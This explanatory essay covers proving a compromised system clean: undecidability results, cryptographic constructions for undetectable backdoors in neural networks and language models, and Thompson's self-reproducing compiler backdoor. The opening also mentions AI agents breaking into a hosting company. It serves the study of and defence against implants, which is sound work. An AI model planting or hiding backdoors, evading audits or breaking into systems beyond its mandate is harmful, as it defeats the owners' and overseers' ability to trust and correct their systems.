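# Finding implants and proving a computer system clean

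## Why one find proves compromise and a clean audit does not prove safety

After the owners of a computer network drive out an intruder who controlled it, something may remain, such as a spare password, an altered program or a changed chip. The owners then have to decide whether to trust the machines again. They can search the machines or rebuild the system from copies they believe to be good. The intruder may be a criminal group, an intelligence service or an AI system. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

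Finding a working implant proves that somebody compromised the system, but a search that finds nothing shows only that these searchers, using these methods, didn't find an implant. The owners are left with the remaining doubt, which is the probability that an implant is still present given all the evidence so far.

### Terms

An implant is anything an intruder leaves in a system to keep access or influence. It can sit in software, in firmware (the low-level programs stored in a device's own memory chips), in hardware or in data. For example, an intruder might add a line to the file that lists who may log in, or alter a hard drive's firmware so that an outsider can secretly recover whatever the owner writes to the disk. *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) cites the hard drive design from the research literature.

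A backdoor is an implant that gives anyone who knows its secret an ability the system's owner did not intend. One real case that Thomas and Francillon analyze is a D-Link router whose configuration page skipped the login for any visitor whose browser sent a particular identification string, about thirty characters long. Some implants involve no such secret and so are not backdoors, such as a program that mails a copy of every new document to an outside address.

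The trigger is the input, date or event that makes a dormant implant act. In the router it was the identification string. The system clock can also be the trigger, so that a backdoor opens only during a chosen period and the machine behaves normally the rest of the time.

An audit is any search of a system for implants, by people or machines. Examples include reading source code, running a virus scanner, and comparing the circuit board with a photograph of a good one. An audit's detection rate is the probability that it finds an implant that is present. If a defender hides twenty test implants and the auditors find fifteen, the estimated detection rate for implants like those twenty is 75 percent. A false alarm occurs when an audit reports an implant where there is none.

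Clean means containing no implant, and any claim that a system is clean must specify which part of the system and which kind of implant it covers. Suppose an auditor compares every operating-system file on a server with the vendor's published copy and all of them match. The server is then clean of altered system files. The comparison doesn't check the network card's firmware, so repeating it would not reveal an implant there. A blind spot is a class of implants that every available audit misses, no matter how often auditors repeat the audits.

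### One instance against every place and every kind

Let I(p, k) stand for "place p in the system contains an implant of kind k". The two conclusions that an audit might support then look like this:

- Compromised: there is some p and some k for which I(p, k) is true.
- Clean: for every p and every k, I(p, k) is false.

One confirmed implant, such as an extra line in a login file, proves that a system is compromised. To prove the system clean, auditors have to rule out every kind of implant in every place one could be. A large network has many such places, but somebody could in principle list them (disks, firmware chips, user accounts, backup tapes, printers). The kinds are harder to list, because nobody knows all the ways to hide an implant and people keep inventing new ones.

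Karl Popper (1902–1994) based his account of what distinguishes science from non-science on this asymmetry. No number of observations can verify a universal statement, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this with the conservation of energy, which amounts to the claim that no perpetual motion machine exists anywhere. One working machine would refute the law, but searching any number of places without finding one would not prove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none elsewhere.

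A computer system holds a finite number of bits, but it usually has too many possible cases to test them all. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would need about seven months, but processors now multiply 64-bit numbers, and trying every pair of those at that speed would take some 10^22 years. Testers can therefore only take samples, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

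Dijkstra's remark was about testing a mechanism as a black box, by feeding in inputs and looking at outputs. He argued that this could not convincingly demonstrate correctness, and his remedy was to look inside. *On the reliability of programs*, which repeats the remark, explains that someone who understands the internal structure can test a few cases and show by reasoning that all the others must work as well. He even hoped that well-built software might need no tests. His remedy is harder to apply after an intrusion, because he was writing about programs designed to be understood, which an intruder's additions are not.

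### What a hostile opponent adds

Bugs are not hidden on purpose, and Bruce Schneier uses this fact to separate reliability from security in his foreword to Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. A reliable program has to work despite random errors and mistakes, which Schneier calls Murphy's computer. He calls the security engineer's problem "programming Satan's computer", a phrase Anderson coined in a paper with Roger Needham.

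A programmer's mistakes do not depend on what the testers plan to try. If a thousand inputs drawn at random from ordinary use all give correct results, the program probably fails only rarely in ordinary use, which is good enough for many purposes. The same results are much weaker evidence that an opponent has not planted a backdoor, because its trigger is an input that ordinary use never produces. A string of thirty characters has more than 10^45 possibilities even if it contains only lowercase letters and digits, so someone testing the D-Link router from outside would have had almost no chance of guessing the right one.

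Even testing every input of a small circuit, the one case in which black-box testing looks conclusive, proves the circuit correct only if its output depends solely on the input. A malicious circuit could count its operations or read a clock, and start giving wrong answers after the test is over.

Looking inside does help, as Dijkstra said it would. The router's string was part of a plain comparison in the program, where a person reading the code could find it. According to Thomas and Francillon, laborious manual analysis of this kind still accounts for the vast majority of real-world discoveries, and the backdoors on record are generally simple, most often a fixed password or some other fixed piece of data. But the record contains only backdoors that somebody found, and simple ones are easier to find, so we can't safely conclude from it that intruders prefer them.

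### When a find counts as proof

Even one find is complicated to establish, because people have to accept that the implant is there before it proves compromise. Popper saw the same complication in science. A statement of the form "there is an X at Y" can refute a theory only after people accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared this acceptance to a jury's verdict, which is reached by rules and on evidence and which a court may later quash.

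Most of what an audit turns up is too weak to prove a compromise. Help Net Security's *How Brandolini's law informs our everyday infosec reality* gives two typical examples: a slightly unusual file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) and an unexpected network connection. Either one easily triggers an alert, but showing that it is harmless takes context and hours of an analyst's time. Until that work is done, the owners can only suspect a compromise.

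For a suspicion to become proof, the analyst has to show that the object works as an implant and that somebody put it there.

Thomas and Francillon specify what an analyst must show to demonstrate a backdoor's function. They divide a backdoor into four parts: an input source, such as a network connection; a trigger; a payload, which is whatever the system does once the trigger fires; and a privileged state, such as an administrator session. The analyst uses the real program to reconstruct a map of its states and the transitions between them. A backdoor counts as detected when the map contains a complete route that reaches the trigger, continues to the payload, and ends in a privileged state. An unreachable suspicious fragment does not count as detected, although on their account, code that only raises privileges and lies outside every normal path indicates intent.

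Showing that someone planted a backdoor deliberately can be easy or impossible. If the program explicitly compares the user's name with a secret word and then opens an administrator session, nobody wrote that by accident. Thomas and Francillon tabulate eleven real-world backdoors, all with such an explicit path, and conclude that the people who implemented them should be held accountable. Intent is harder to show when the backdoor takes the form of a bug, such as a buffer overflow. In this common programming error, a program copies more input into a stretch of memory than the stretch can hold, so the surplus overwrites whatever lies next to it. A skilled attacker can use this to take over the program. A programmer can make the error by accident, but an intruder can also insert it on purpose. Thomas and Francillon call the planted version a deniable backdoor and argue that nobody can distinguish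 it from an accident on technical grounds alone.

The remaining evidence is circumstantial. Version-control logs show who inserted a line and when, as they did for a failed attempt in 2003 to plant a backdoor in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. If there is no log, an analyst can compare successive versions of the program and ask whether the change had any legitimate purpose. Thomas and Francillon concede that such arguments rest on human intuition and fall short of concrete proof of intent.

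If the owners only want to close the hole, they need to show only what the suspected implant does, because an exploitable bug is dangerous whoever made it. To conclude that this intruder planted it, they also need to show how it got there, since it may be the manufacturer's own. Many vendors describe the backdoors in their products as leftover debugging functions. Even a fully proven find covers only one place in the system. After removing it, the owners still have to ask whether there are implants anywhere else, and they now know that the intruder leaves them.

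### "No evidence of compromise" and "evidence of no compromise"

Companies that have suffered an intrusion often announce that they have found no evidence of compromise in some part of their systems. This describes what the company knows, so it is true whether a competent team searched for a month, nobody looked, or the logs that would have held the evidence never existed. Evidence that the system is not compromised requires an observation that would have been less likely if an implant were there. A clean audit is such an observation only to the extent that the audit would have caught the implant. The detection rate for an implant in a blind spot is zero, so a clean result is no evidence that such an implant is absent.

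Herley (2016) makes the same point about security in general in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A system with no known vulnerability might be secure, or it might have a vulnerability that nobody has found yet, and a lack of incidents does not show which is true. Similarly, a password that nobody has guessed may still be guessed later. Herley reports using a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident.

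His argument is partly about time. Calling a system "secure" is a claim about future attacks, so no present observation can confirm it. "Clean" describes only the present, and an implant either is in the machine today or is not. That makes "clean" easier to test but also weaker, since a new attack can compromise a clean machine tomorrow.

Herley also concludes that no observation can disprove a claim that a system is insecure. New attacks, whether observed or imagined, can always justify adding a countermeasure, but no observation can justify removing one. The same holds for the claim that an implant remains somewhere in the system, so owners who refuse to restore service until someone disproves it will never restore service.

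### The strong claim and the defensible one

An audit can establish absence in some ordinary cases. Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra himself allowed for exceptions to the rule in its title. If a function accepts only a small enough finite set of inputs, testers can try every one. Even where the inputs are infinite, tests establish the absence of bugs for the inputs tested. Programmers have also written machine-checked proofs that a program does what its specification requires. And an auditor who compares a file bit by bit with a good copy can show that nobody has altered it, so long as the copy and the comparing machine are trustworthy.

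Each of these successes involves a narrow claim and a stated set of assumptions. Engineers who write assurance cases (structured arguments that a system has some required property) deliberately work this way. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes a negative claim as one asserting that the code lacks specific weaknesses, with an explicit argument linking the claim to its evidence. Herley does not object to formal proofs of this sort. He notes that each begins from assumptions about what an attacker cannot do, and that if an assumption is wrong, a successful attack will expose it.

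The defensible claim is that no search can establish the absence of every kind of implant in a complex system, though narrower claims can be proved. Results in computability theory and cryptography support this in theory, and arithmetic that Dijkstra applied to program correctness shows the practical difficulty. If each of N components is right with probability p, the whole is right with a probability of something like p^N. If auditors are 99.99 percent sure that each of 10,000 components is clean, the chance that all of them are clean is about 37 percent. The formula assumes that the components are independent, and an intruder need not compromise them independently. But auditors should still be less sure of the whole system than of any one component, because the intruder needs only one that they wrongly cleared.

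A serious objection to the defensible claim is that comparison with a good copy requires no list of the kinds of implant to look for. If every bit on a disk matches, the disk's contents are unaltered, however ingenious the technique. This is the main reason why comparing and rebuilding accomplish more than searching for known signs of an intruder. But the result depends on the good copy, the machine that does the comparing and the hardware underneath, and each of these could hold an implant of its own. The method also works only for things that are supposed to stay the same. A company can compare its operating system with the vendor's release, but it has no such reference for its customer database, which changes with every order.

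## What computability theory and cryptography prove about hidden backdoors

Computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot work out, rules out a program that can read any other program and always report correctly whether it contains an implant, though with wide exceptions. Such a program would help an auditor who cannot list every kind of implant. Cryptography shows that an auditor could find some backdoors in principle, but would need more computing time than anybody will ever have. In one case from 2026, even unlimited computing time hardly helps.

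### A program that contradicts its detector

The best-known proof concerns viruses. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that alters other programs so that they carry a copy of it, possibly a modified copy. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given the text of any program, D always finishes, and it answers "virus" if the program is one and "not a virus" otherwise. Cohen's proof consists of writing a program P that has D built into it and works like this:

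1. Run D on the text of P itself.
2. If D answers "virus", stop.
3. If D answers "not a virus", infect another program.

If the detector D classifies the program P as a virus, P stops without infecting anything, so D has raised a false alarm. If D classifies P as not a virus, P infects another program, so D has missed a virus. Repairing D produces a new detector, and the same method produces a new program that it misclassifies.

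If the infection in step 3 is replaced with a backdoor that opens an administrator session for anyone who types a certain word, the same reasoning shows that no program can detect every backdoor without error.

Cohen also considered a detector that watches programs run instead of reading them. His counterexample was the compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus, but only when somebody feeds it that particular input. To tell a harmful run from a legitimate one, the detector would have to judge the input by reading it, which is the same problem as judging a program by reading it.

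He also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two do the same thing. An auditor can still compare two files bit by bit, but if they differ, no general method can determine whether the difference changes what the program does.

Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, covers all such cases. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The theorem therefore applies to whether a program opens an administrator session for somebody without a password, but not to whether it is longer than a thousand lines, which a machine can check from the text.

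No algorithm can detect backdoors perfectly, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Suppose someone adds a rule to a clean login program: when a user types "swordfish", run some program M, and if M finishes, open an administrator session. The altered login program has a working backdoor if and only if M finishes. A perfect backdoor detector could therefore tell whether any program M finishes, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

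### One virus that defeats every detector

Cohen thought that individual viruses were a different matter. Any particular virus, he wrote, can be detected by some particular scheme. His own sample virus marked each infected file with the number 1234567, so a scanner only had to look for that number. (An attacker who knew about the scanner could change the marker to 123456.)

Cohen proved that for every detector there is a virus it gets wrong. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, Chess and White (2000) proved the stronger result that there is a single virus no detector can detect without error, even if the detector's makers have a copy of the virus and have analyzed it completely.

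Their virus changes form as it spreads. It contains a subroutine that it runs on its own text before spreading. If the subroutine returns "true", the program stops. Otherwise the program spreads, replacing the subroutine in the new copy with a randomly generated program. Any detector could therefore be the subroutine in some possible descendant. As with P and D, that descendant spreads only if the detector fails to flag it. The result also holds under a looser standard that lets the detector mistake one virus for another, as long as it never flags a harmless program.

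Chess and White acknowledged that this matters little to a virus scanner. A scanner could catch every working copy of their virus by flagging every program with the same general shape. Its false alarms would be programs that resemble the virus but don't spread, which innocent users are unlikely to have. They saw no reason to doubt that a scanner could detect the virus well enough for all practical purposes, and they called their title deliberately provocative.

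### What undecidability leaves open

These theorems show only that no single mechanical method can give the right answer for every possible program. An auditor investigating an intrusion rarely needs such a method, because the audit covers particular programs on particular machines. The theorems don't rule out proving that one of those programs is safe. For example, a short proof can establish that a program that adds two numbers and stops has no backdoor.

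The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which real machines lack. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states. If it returns to an earlier state and receives the same inputs, it repeats itself, so an auditor with enough time could follow every possible run until it ended or began to loop. Whether a real machine contains a backdoor is therefore decidable in principle. But as with Dijkstra's multiplier, there are far too many cases to try in practice. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

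An auditor may reject whatever nobody can prove safe, and this is the exception that matters most to defenders. Cohen's proof rules out a detector that makes no errors, but it allows one that catches every implant and raises some false alarms. The crudest such detector rejects every program. Better ones accept programs that fit a form simple enough to check or that come with a proof of safety (proof-carrying code), but they still reject many clean programs. Cohen saw the same problem with cautious rules about which users may share information. The rules blocked more and more harmless sharing and pushed the system toward complete isolation. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, argues that the impossibility results are a reason to redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice, not a reason to give up.

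Undecidability by itself is a weak argument against audits. It refutes any vendor's claim to detect all implants, known and unknown, without error, but it doesn't show that an intruder can hide anything from a patient auditor who is willing to discard suspicious software.

### The cost of guessing a trigger

The stronger arguments are about how much computation a search would take. Suppose a backdoor opens when it receives one particular string of 128 bits (16 bytes). There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A tester who tries a trillion random strings every second for a year tries about 3.2 × 10^19 of them, which gives about a one in 10^19 chance of hitting the trigger. A billion testers working at that speed without overlapping would have about one chance in ten billion.

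If a program stores its trigger openly, as the D-Link router did, an auditor can find it by reading the code instead of guessing. But an intruder can store a cryptographic hash of the trigger instead, and there is no known practical way to recover the trigger from the hash. The program hashes each input and compares the result with the stored hash. The auditor can't work out the trigger from this code, but can see that a match opens an administrator session, which is enough reason to reject the program.

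It is therefore easy to hide the trigger from everybody, but harder to hide the backdoor's existence from an auditor who can read the whole program. Most proofs that the second is possible concern neural networks.

### What "undetectable" means

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on large tables of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody chooses the weights individually, so an auditor can't ask what a particular weight is for, as they could with a line of ordinary code.

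*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into classes) to approve or refuse loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants instructions for changing the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank will approve the loan. The bank tests the classifier on real past applications and finds it accurate, because applications altered in that way almost never occur by chance.

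Their definition uses three procedures. *Train* is the honest way of producing a classifier. *Backdoor* produces a classifier together with a secret key. *Activate* uses the key to change any input very slightly so that the backdoored classifier reverses its answer.

A game can illustrate what "undetectable" means here. A referee tosses a coin to choose between Train and Backdoor, runs the chosen procedure, and hands the resulting classifier to an auditor, who guesses which procedure produced it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient auditor can do noticeably better than chance. An auditor is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Exhaustive search is not efficient, because its time usually doubles with every bit added.

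The definition has a weaker and a stronger version. Under black-box undetectability, the auditor may submit inputs and see the outputs but may not look inside the network. This matches the testing that Dijkstra criticized. Under white-box undetectability, the auditor receives a complete description of the network, including every weight. This version is much stronger because it also covers the remedy Dijkstra recommended.

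### Digital signatures and behavior

Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can use digital signatures to plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. In a signature scheme, the owner of a private key can sign a message, and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, producing a valid signature for a new message is believed to be infeasible.

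The malicious trainer takes an ordinary classifier and adds a check that treats some of the input's least significant digits as a signature on the rest of the input. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it gives its ordinary answer. An auditor who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference, even with the original classifier available for comparison. The trainer doesn't need the training data, and the construction relies on one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography, that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist.

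A secret password would also resist guessing, but anyone who saw it used once could use it again. A signature is valid only for the input it signs, so even somebody who has collected many triggered inputs can't make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. If investigators recovered a triggered input from the bank's logs, they could replay it to demonstrate the backdoor, but they could not trigger the backdoor with any other application.

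Anyone who can examine the weights, however, may find the part of the network that checks signatures. The theorem is about behavior only.

### Tampering with nothing but the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem for auditors who see everything covers a narrower class of models, those trained with a method called Random Fourier Features. The trainer first draws a large set of random vectors from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. These vectors stay fixed and turn each input into a list of features, and training then fits a simple classifier to those features.

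The malicious trainer uses the data the client prescribed and follows this method exactly, except for drawing the random vectors from a different distribution, which looks normal but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Anybody who knows the direction can use it to alter inputs and flip the classifier's answers. The proof shows that no efficient auditor can tell the two distributions apart, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers, unless a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is easy. Its difficulty depends on that of lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers base the newer encryption standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, on problems of the same family.

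A similar theorem covers random networks with a single hidden layer, under a different assumption about detecting faint patterns in noise.

These results hold only if the trainer controls the randomness. A client can block the attack by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this defense but note that it works only when the client wants computing power from the trainer and already knows how to train the model.

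The Random Fourier Features backdoor also has a flaw. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that a person without the key can efficiently compute alterations that fool the model better than those made with the key. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over other attackers. Usefulness needs a separate proof, and the 2022 work proved only that this backdoor is undetectable.

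The theory also limits what an auditor can certify. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input often make a classifier err, even if nobody planted a backdoor. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers without this weakness. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, a trainer could produce a classifier that has the weakness on every input and that no efficient test can tell from a sound one. To certify a classifier as sound, an auditor would then need to know how the trainer produced it.

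### Obfuscating the honest models too

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks produced by any training method, if the honest trainer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Companies have an innocent reason to obfuscate a network, since its weights can reveal trade secrets and private training data.

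The theorem relies on a demanding form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

A simplified construction shows how such a guarantee can hide a backdoor. It adds a check to an honest network. The check uses a fixed formula to expand part of the input into a long string, then compares the result with a stored number. The formula can produce only a tiny fraction of all long strings, so if the stored number is truly random, almost certainly no input matches it. The network then behaves exactly as it did before, and obfuscation hides the check. A malicious trainer can instead compute the stored number by applying the formula to a secret input, which then opens the backdoor. If the formula is a good pseudorandom generator, nobody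 can efficiently tell its output from a random number. An auditor therefore can't distinguish the honest network from the one with the random number, or that one from the backdoored network.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Cryptographers have candidates for both, but known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for a real network. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They also sketch a version for language models, which further assumes a way to hide the secret input in natural-looking text.

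The auditor in the theorem can't tell honest models from backdoored ones because the theorem assumes both are obfuscated. It therefore doesn't apply to an owner who refuses all obfuscated networks, though that owner must also reject honest suppliers who obfuscate.

### Sparse secrets in networks people use

The theorems from 2022 and 2024 covered models that few people deploy. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers pre-trained image classifiers of the kind that anyone can publish or download on a site such as Hugging Face. The attacker does not need to take part in training and only edits the weights afterwards.

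The edit affects the network's fully connected layers, which turn the features of an image into a final answer. In each of these layers, the attacker picks a secret direction that involves at most about the square root of the number of inputs, so 22 or fewer in a layer with 512. The attacker slightly changes some of the weights along this direction, so that a faint pattern added to an image carries through the layers and makes the network assign the image to the class the attacker chose. Finally, the attacker adds random noise to the edited weights to hide the change.

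Detecting the nudge amounts to the detection version of sparse principal component analysis (Sparse PCA), a statistical problem in which one must decide whether a set of samples is pure noise or noise that varies slightly more along one unknown direction involving few coordinates. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this when the extra variation is small enough, because such an algorithm would also solve planted clique, a graph theory problem for which they have long sought an efficient algorithm without success.

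Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three network designs and three image collections. On one collection, CIFAR-10, the attack made the networks assign 93.5 to 99.6 percent of triggered images to the chosen class, depending on the design. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and three published detectors did little better than chance.

In this theorem, "clean" networks are copies of the original with the same sort of noise added to their weights as in the backdoored network, but without the nudge. Choudhary and colleagues create these copies because a pre-trained network has one fixed set of weights, so there is no natural family of honest networks to compare it with. The noisy copies count as clean because they give the same answers as the original, under a condition on how confidently the original classifies its inputs. The theorem shows that no efficient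 auditor can tell a backdoored network from a noisy clean one. It doesn't cover comparison with the original, and anyone who has the original weights will see at once that they have changed. An owner who knows that the supplier never adds noise could also reject any network that shows signs of it. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector shouldn't reject a network that works properly and has no backdoor. That is reasonable for a site that screens thousands of models, but an owner recovering from an intrusion may gladly accept such false alarms.

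### Models so alike that computing power hardly helps

In all the theorems so far, an auditor with unlimited computing time could win the game. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues largely ruled this out.

Their theorem applies to networks whose first layer multiplies the input, a list x of n whole numbers, by a table A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and training never changes them. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so inputs to them that are far apart can't produce outputs that are very close together, and inputs that are very close together can't produce outputs that are far apart.

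The backdoor is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the first layer gives nearly the same result for x + z as for x, and so does the whole network. Someone who knows z can therefore change every number in any input by one and get almost the same output. This is the opposite of the earlier backdoors, which make similar inputs produce different outputs. An attacker could use it, for example, to make a system report a false match.

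An outsider receives A and has to search for a suitable z among 2^n candidates, which is infeasible if the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The malicious trainer avoids this search by picking z at random first, then drawing each row of A at random from the rows that nearly cancel against z. This takes almost no extra work, and the trainer does everything else honestly.

Bogdanov and colleagues then prove that the two ways of producing the network yield nearly the same probability distribution over complete networks. They measure the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two procedures give to any event. A network passing an auditor's test is such an event, so the distance limits how well any test can tell the two procedures apart, however much computing it uses. The distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic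 factors. This bound needs no cryptographic assumption. The theorem uses the lattice assumption only to show that outsiders can't find a z of their own.

Honest and backdoored tables differ slightly, and a simple test tells them apart nearly as well as any test could. The auditor squares every entry of A and adds up the squares. In an honest table the sum averages mn. In a backdoored table each row has almost no component along z, which lowers the average by about 1 per row, or m in total. With m = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, the honest average is a billion and the backdoor lowers it by about 1,000, but the sum varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 45,000. The difference is only about 2 percent of that standard deviation, so the test is barely better than guessing. Repeating the test on the same table gives the same sum, so an auditor could detect the pattern only by pooling many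 thousands of networks from the same dishonest trainer.

### Why finding the weak point need not prove tampering

An auditor with unlimited computing time could try all 2^n lists and find a z that nearly cancels against every row of A. This would not prove a compromise, even though it would look like a confirmed implant, because honest networks contain such lists too. With so many candidates, some will nearly cancel by chance, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of such lists is close to its average in almost every random table. The two distributions are so close because planting one more solution among so many hardly changes the table.

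A backdoored network differs from an honest one in that somebody knows one of its weak points, and that knowledge isn't stored in the network. A planted buffer overflow is deniable because nobody can tell from the code whether it was an accident. A weak point in a network is even poorer evidence of tampering, because nearly every honest network has them too.

Anyone who presents a suitable z almost certainly helped produce the network, because no outsider could have found z by any feasible search. Bogdanov and colleagues propose that honest trainers use this to prove that a network is theirs.

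The deniability has a limit, which their experiments illustrate. In tables with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, they planted lists for which Az had a length of less than a billionth. In the same tables, none of three search methods found a list that gave a length below 0.03. Honest tables of that size almost never contain a list that cancels as well as the planted ones, so finding one by exhaustive search would be strong evidence of tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that backdoored and honest networks are no longer statistically close when the planted cancellation is this exact, but suggest that telling them apart may still be infeasible in practice. A trainer who wants deniability against unlimited computation must accept a backdoor only about as strong as the weak points that arise by chance.

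The paper's working demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The square root of 256/784 is 0.57, so the formula guarantees very little here. The guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses its input far more than this. The paper leaves the exact distance for future work.

The conditions of the theorems differ enough that a table helps.

| Result | What the auditor may see | Models covered | What the attacker must control | Assumption |
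|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Answers to chosen inputs | Any classifier | The finished model | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Weights, training data and random numbers | Random Fourier Features; a variant for random networks with one hidden layer | The random numbers used in training | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard; Sparse PCA for the variant |
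| Kalavasis and colleagues | All weights | Any network, if honest ones are obfuscated too | The finished model and its obfuscation | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Choudhary and colleagues | All weights, but not the original's | Pre-trained image classifiers | The weights after training, including added noise | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Networks with a fixed, random, compressing first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs | The random numbers in the first layer | None for closeness; hard lattice problems to keep others from finding z |

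### How far the results carry over to ordinary software

The theorems of Cohen, Rice, and Chess and White are about programs in general, so they apply directly to ordinary software. The signature construction does too, because a login service or a router can check a signature as easily as a classifier can. No amount of testing from outside will then reveal the backdoor.

The white-box theorems carry over to ordinary software much less well. All their constructions, except the one that relies on obfuscation, hide a secret among numbers that would also look random in a model without a backdoor. Neural networks contain millions of such numbers, but ordinary source code contains few, because most lines have a purpose that a reader can check, and a reader is likely to question an unexplained block of random data.

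Some ordinary programs do contain numbers that should look random, though, mainly cryptographic keys. Suppose a server installs any update that carries a valid signature from its vendor. An intruder who replaces the vendor's public key on the server with their own can then install anything. The code is unchanged, and every line of it has a legitimate purpose. Only one random-looking number is different. An auditor can't tell whose key it is by studying the number, but can immediately check whether it is the vendor's by comparing it with the key the vendor publishes.

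Comparison with a trusted copy also works against most of the backdoors in the table. The theorems are about telling honest products from dishonest ones without such a copy. If the owners stored a copy of a network's weights before the intruder arrived, they can compare the files and ignore the cryptography. They have no trusted copy if the intruder was already present during training or if they distrust the supplier.

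Indistinguishability obfuscation is the only white-box method that cryptographers have devised for programs in general, so in principle an intruder could use it to hide a backdoor in ordinary software from auditors who read every instruction. But it is impractically slow, and it would work only where obfuscated code is normal. If a system's owners expect readable source, an auditor would remove the obfuscated part first.

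## How a capable adversary defeats an inspection

An audit misses an implant if the intruder controls the audit's tools, if the implant stays dormant during the tests, if the auditors mistake it for a programmer's error, if they stop after finding a different implant, or if it sits in a part that nobody searches. People have known about all of these methods for years, and they work well enough that an intruder rarely needs advanced cryptography. An adversary more capable than its auditors can combine them and practice the attack beforehand.

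### Compromising the tools

Auditors rely on programs to examine a computer. For example, the operating system lists the files, and a compiler translates the source code that auditors read into the code that the machine runs. If the intruder has altered one of these programs, what the auditors see may not match what the machine does.

The best-known example comes from Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he explained in three stages how he had made a compiler plant a backdoor without leaving a trace in any source code.

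Thompson began with an old student puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. He needed two properties of such programs. Another program can easily write them, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which they copy along with themselves.

Next he showed that a compiler can keep information that is no longer in its source code. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. To make C accept the code \v for a vertical tab, which is character number 11, a programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, because the existing compiler doesn't recognize \v. The compiler built from that source does recognize \v, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with \v. Every later compiler built this way will still turn \v into 11, although the number no longer appears in the source.

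Finally, Thompson used the same method to hide a backdoor. He added code to the compiler that recognized the Unix login program and compiled it to accept a password he knew as well as the user's own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this code, so he added a second piece that recognized the compiler itself and inserted both pieces into it. After compiling and installing this version, he could delete both pieces from the source. The installed compiler would still insert them into any new version of the compiler built from the clean source.

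An auditor could then read every line of the login program's and the compiler's source code and find nothing wrong. Recompiling both from that clean source with the existing compiler would put the backdoor back.

Thompson had read of the idea in a US Air Force critique of Multics, an earlier operating system, but couldn't trace the document. It was a 1974 security evaluation by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. They pointed out that a backdoor in the Multics compiler could survive even a complete recompilation of the system, because the compiler was written in the language it compiled.

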